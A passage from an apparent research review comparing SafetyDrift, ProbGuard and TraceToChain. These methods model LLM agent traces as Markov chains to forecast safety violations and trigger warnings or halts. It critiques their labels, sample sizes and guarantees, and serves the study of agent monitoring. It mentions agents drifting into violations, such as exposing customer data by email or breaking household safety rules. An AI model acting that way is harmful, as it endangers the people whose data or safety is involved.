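Fixed rules labeled 85% of steps based on the tool the agent used and the sensitivity of the files involved. Claude Haiku, a smaller model, labeled the rest. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that the labels do not reflect the content of an action. If an agent reads customer records, removes every personal detail and emails a harmless summary, the run still counts as violated. The labels also rate every shell command as equally risky, whether it lists a folder or deletes one.

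This matters most for communication tasks. Many of them ask the agent to read internal material and send something to someone, so the agent may reach the violated state just by doing the task properly. The 100% violation rate may therefore reflect the tasks and the labels more than the agent. The same problem affects the comparison with language-model judges, since the labels would count it as a missed violation when a judge correctly passed a harmless email.

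Dhodapkar and Pishori also ran 19 traces with Claude Haiku as the agent. The probability of moving from the mild state to the violated state was 11.6%, compared with 11.9% for Sonnet on the same tasks. They suggest that task structure and access to tools drive the drift more than the model does. But labels that depend only on tools would produce similar probabilities even if one model cleaned its emails carefully and the other didn't.

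### ProbGuard

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first circulated as *Pro2Guard*, defines a state by a list of yes/no facts about the agent's surroundings. The rule that a household robot must not put a fork in a running microwave needs only two facts, whether the fork is in the microwave and whether the microwave is on. These give four states, one of which is unsafe. ProbGuard counts transitions between states in recorded runs, uses the counts to calculate the probability that the current run will never reach an unsafe state, and warns if this probability falls below a threshold. In one example the probability is 86% and the threshold is 90%, so ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's prompt.

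A run can return to a safer state here, because the robot can switch the microwave off before it picks up the fork. Once the microwave has been on with the fork inside, the rule is broken, even if the robot removes the fork a step later.

Some rules involve time, such as stopping within ten seconds when a yellow light and a stop line are ahead. A chain that records only the present can't check this, so ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state, which keeps only the part of the past that matters for the rule. At ten control cycles per second, the countdown needs 103 values: idle, 100 down to 0, and violated.

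The probability of *never* reaching an unsafe state can be above zero only if the chain has a way to stay safe permanently. If every step carries a 1% chance of an unsafe state and a 9% chance of finishing safely, the run stays safe with probability $9/10 = 90\%$. Without the safe ending, the probability is zero. Reaching the destination can be a safe ending in ProbGuard's driving scenarios, but SafetyDrift has no such state.

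Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested a monitor on household tasks, using an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. When the monitor added warnings to the prompt, unsafe behaviour fell by 65.4% and the agent completed 80.4% as many tasks as it did without the monitor. A strict version that halted the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.6%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with warnings.

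If warnings based on a Markov chain reduce unsafe behaviour, that doesn't show the chain's probabilities are accurate, since any reminder of the rule might help. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied warnings from language models that predict the consequences of an action. They found that safety gains could persist after they corrupted the predictions, and that the predictions became less reliable for actions further ahead.

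The driving tests measured prediction more directly, but the driving software, Apollo, is not a language model. In seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law, ProbGuard always warned beforehand. At a threshold of 0.3, which produced no false alarms, the warning came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. At 0.7, the earliest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead. A warning 0.01 seconds ahead is too late to help, so the 100% detection rate overstates how useful the warnings would be.

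Each driving chain came from only 30 traces. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues prove that with enough data the estimated probability will be close to the true one, but they say 30 traces are far too few for this guarantee. By their formula, keeping the error to at most five percentage points with 95% confidence in an eight-state chain takes about 1,400 visits to a state with two equally likely next moves, provided that errors in single transitions are not amplified in the final probability. The requirement grows with the square of the amplification factor, which they put at between 10 million and 100 million for driving. The guarantee also assumes that the process is a Markov chain, and more data can't correct for states that leave out something important.

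Small samples make probability estimates especially unreliable for rare transitions. ProbGuard's standard method adds one to the count of every permitted transition so that unseen ones are not treated as impossible. If a state has been visited eight times and has four permitted successors, a successor that never occurred gets a probability of $1/12 = 8.3\%$. If that successor is the unsafe state, most of the predicted risk may come from the added count. In the driving tests, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues instead used the observed frequencies, which give an unseen accident a probability of zero.

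Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, tested ProbGuard's method on five sets of agent logs, using the type of the latest action as the state instead of hand-written facts. They measured how often the method gave a failed run a higher risk than a successful one. Guessing would score 50%, and the method scored between 53% and 72%. These were the best of 20 settings for each dataset, and Cho and colleagues reversed the ranking wherever that raised the score. On one set of coding runs the method scored 68%, while run length alone scored 66%. The test concerned failed tasks rather than broken rules, and Cho and colleagues were promoting a competing method. Still, the results suggest that ProbGuard depends heavily on experts choosing the right facts.

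### TraceToChain

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* describes TraceToChain, software that groups similar steps into states and fits a chain ending in success or failure. The software converts each step into a list of features, such as the type of tool and whether the step is a retry. A clustering algorithm chooses the number of groups, so nobody has to define the states in advance. Before accepting the chain, the software compares first-order and second-order versions and checks whether successful runs finish when the chain predicts.

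The timing test is weak by itself. When the researchers generated 15 sets of traces from a process with second-order memory, the timing test rejected none, while the comparison of orders rejected all 15. A chain can therefore reproduce the timing of success almost perfectly and still be wrong about the steps that lead to it. The test also doesn't measure when failures happen, which matters more for safety.

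SafetyDrift's first-order chain would probably fail the comparison of orders. Moving to second order improves the log-likelihood by 0.085 per transition. If that holds across the 2,375 training transitions, the total gain is about 200. The criterion selects the second-order chain if the gain exceeds the number of free probabilities it adds, which is at most 80 with five levels.

TraceToChain also gives an uncertainty interval for each probability. In one example, an agent that is retrying has an estimated 3.4% chance of succeeding at the next step, with a 95% interval from 0.4% to 9.2%. The interval shows that a forecast based on this estimate could be wrong by a large factor.

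Another diagnostic looks for hidden differences between runs by comparing how often repeated runs all succeed with how often they would if they were independent. The same comparison works for violations in SafetyDrift's data, where 52% of runs contained one. If a single chain described every task, two runs would both contain a violation 27% of the time. The rates in the table give 46% for two runs of the same task type, so run outcomes alone are enough to show that a single chain can't describe these tasks.

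For the main validation, the researchers generated 400 artificial traces for each of seven agent frameworks, fitted chains to half of them and tested the chains on the other half. The predicted probability of success by a given step was never off by more than 5.3 percentage points, and all seven chains passed the timing test. Because the traces came from true Markov chains with some noise added, the experiment shows that the software can recover a chain when there is one. The researchers say it does not prove that real agent traces are Markov.

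### States, recovery and the length of the forecast

| | SafetyDrift | ProbGuard | TraceToChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Most sensitive data and most powerful tool so far, plus reversibility | Which chosen facts are true now | Group of similar steps |
| Can a run return to a safer state? | No | Yes, until it reaches an unsafe one | Yes, until success or failure |
| Safe ending | None | Possible, depending on the states | Task success |
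| Data behind the main test | 357 simulated traces | 30 traces per driving scenario, plus household tasks | 400 artificial traces per framework |

SafetyDrift's one-way state makes sense for data exposure. An agent that has read a password still has it in its transcript 20 steps later, even if it has done nothing wrong since. The one-way state makes less sense for tool power, because using the network once doesn't make the agent more dangerous afterwards. ProbGuard's states can represent repair, but only if somebody has included the relevant fact in them, such as whether the test file has been restored.

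Neither ProbGuard nor TraceToChain gives a recovery probability $r$ for rule violations. ProbGuard treats a run as failed once it reaches the unsafe state, whatever happens afterwards. TraceToChain's groups describe kinds of activity, so an agent can leave the "retry" group without having fixed anything. It could even break a rule, never repair the damage and still end in the success state. On coding runs, Cho and colleagues report a 95.7% rate of recovery within two steps from states associated with failure, but their states are also types of action, so an agent can change state without correcting its mistake.

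Errors in the fitted probabilities have little time to accumulate when a chain forecasts only a few steps ahead, on tasks like those in its training data. SafetyDrift's five-step horizon is reasonable in this respect, despite the problems with its labels. ProbGuard's longest warning, 38.66 seconds, corresponds to 387 control cycles, but ProbGuard fitted its chain to earlier runs of similar scenarios and did not have to predict beyond their length.

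Short runs can't show whether the transition probabilities stay the same at later steps. The few runs that reach step 20 or 25 may also come from unusual tasks. Splitting the data by run, as SafetyDrift and TraceToChain do, doesn't help, because the test runs are about as long as the training runs. A researcher could instead fit the chain to the first ten steps of each run and compare its predictions with what happens from step 11 onwards. Even if the chain passed this test on 25-step runs, there would be little reason to trust its forecast for step 1,000.
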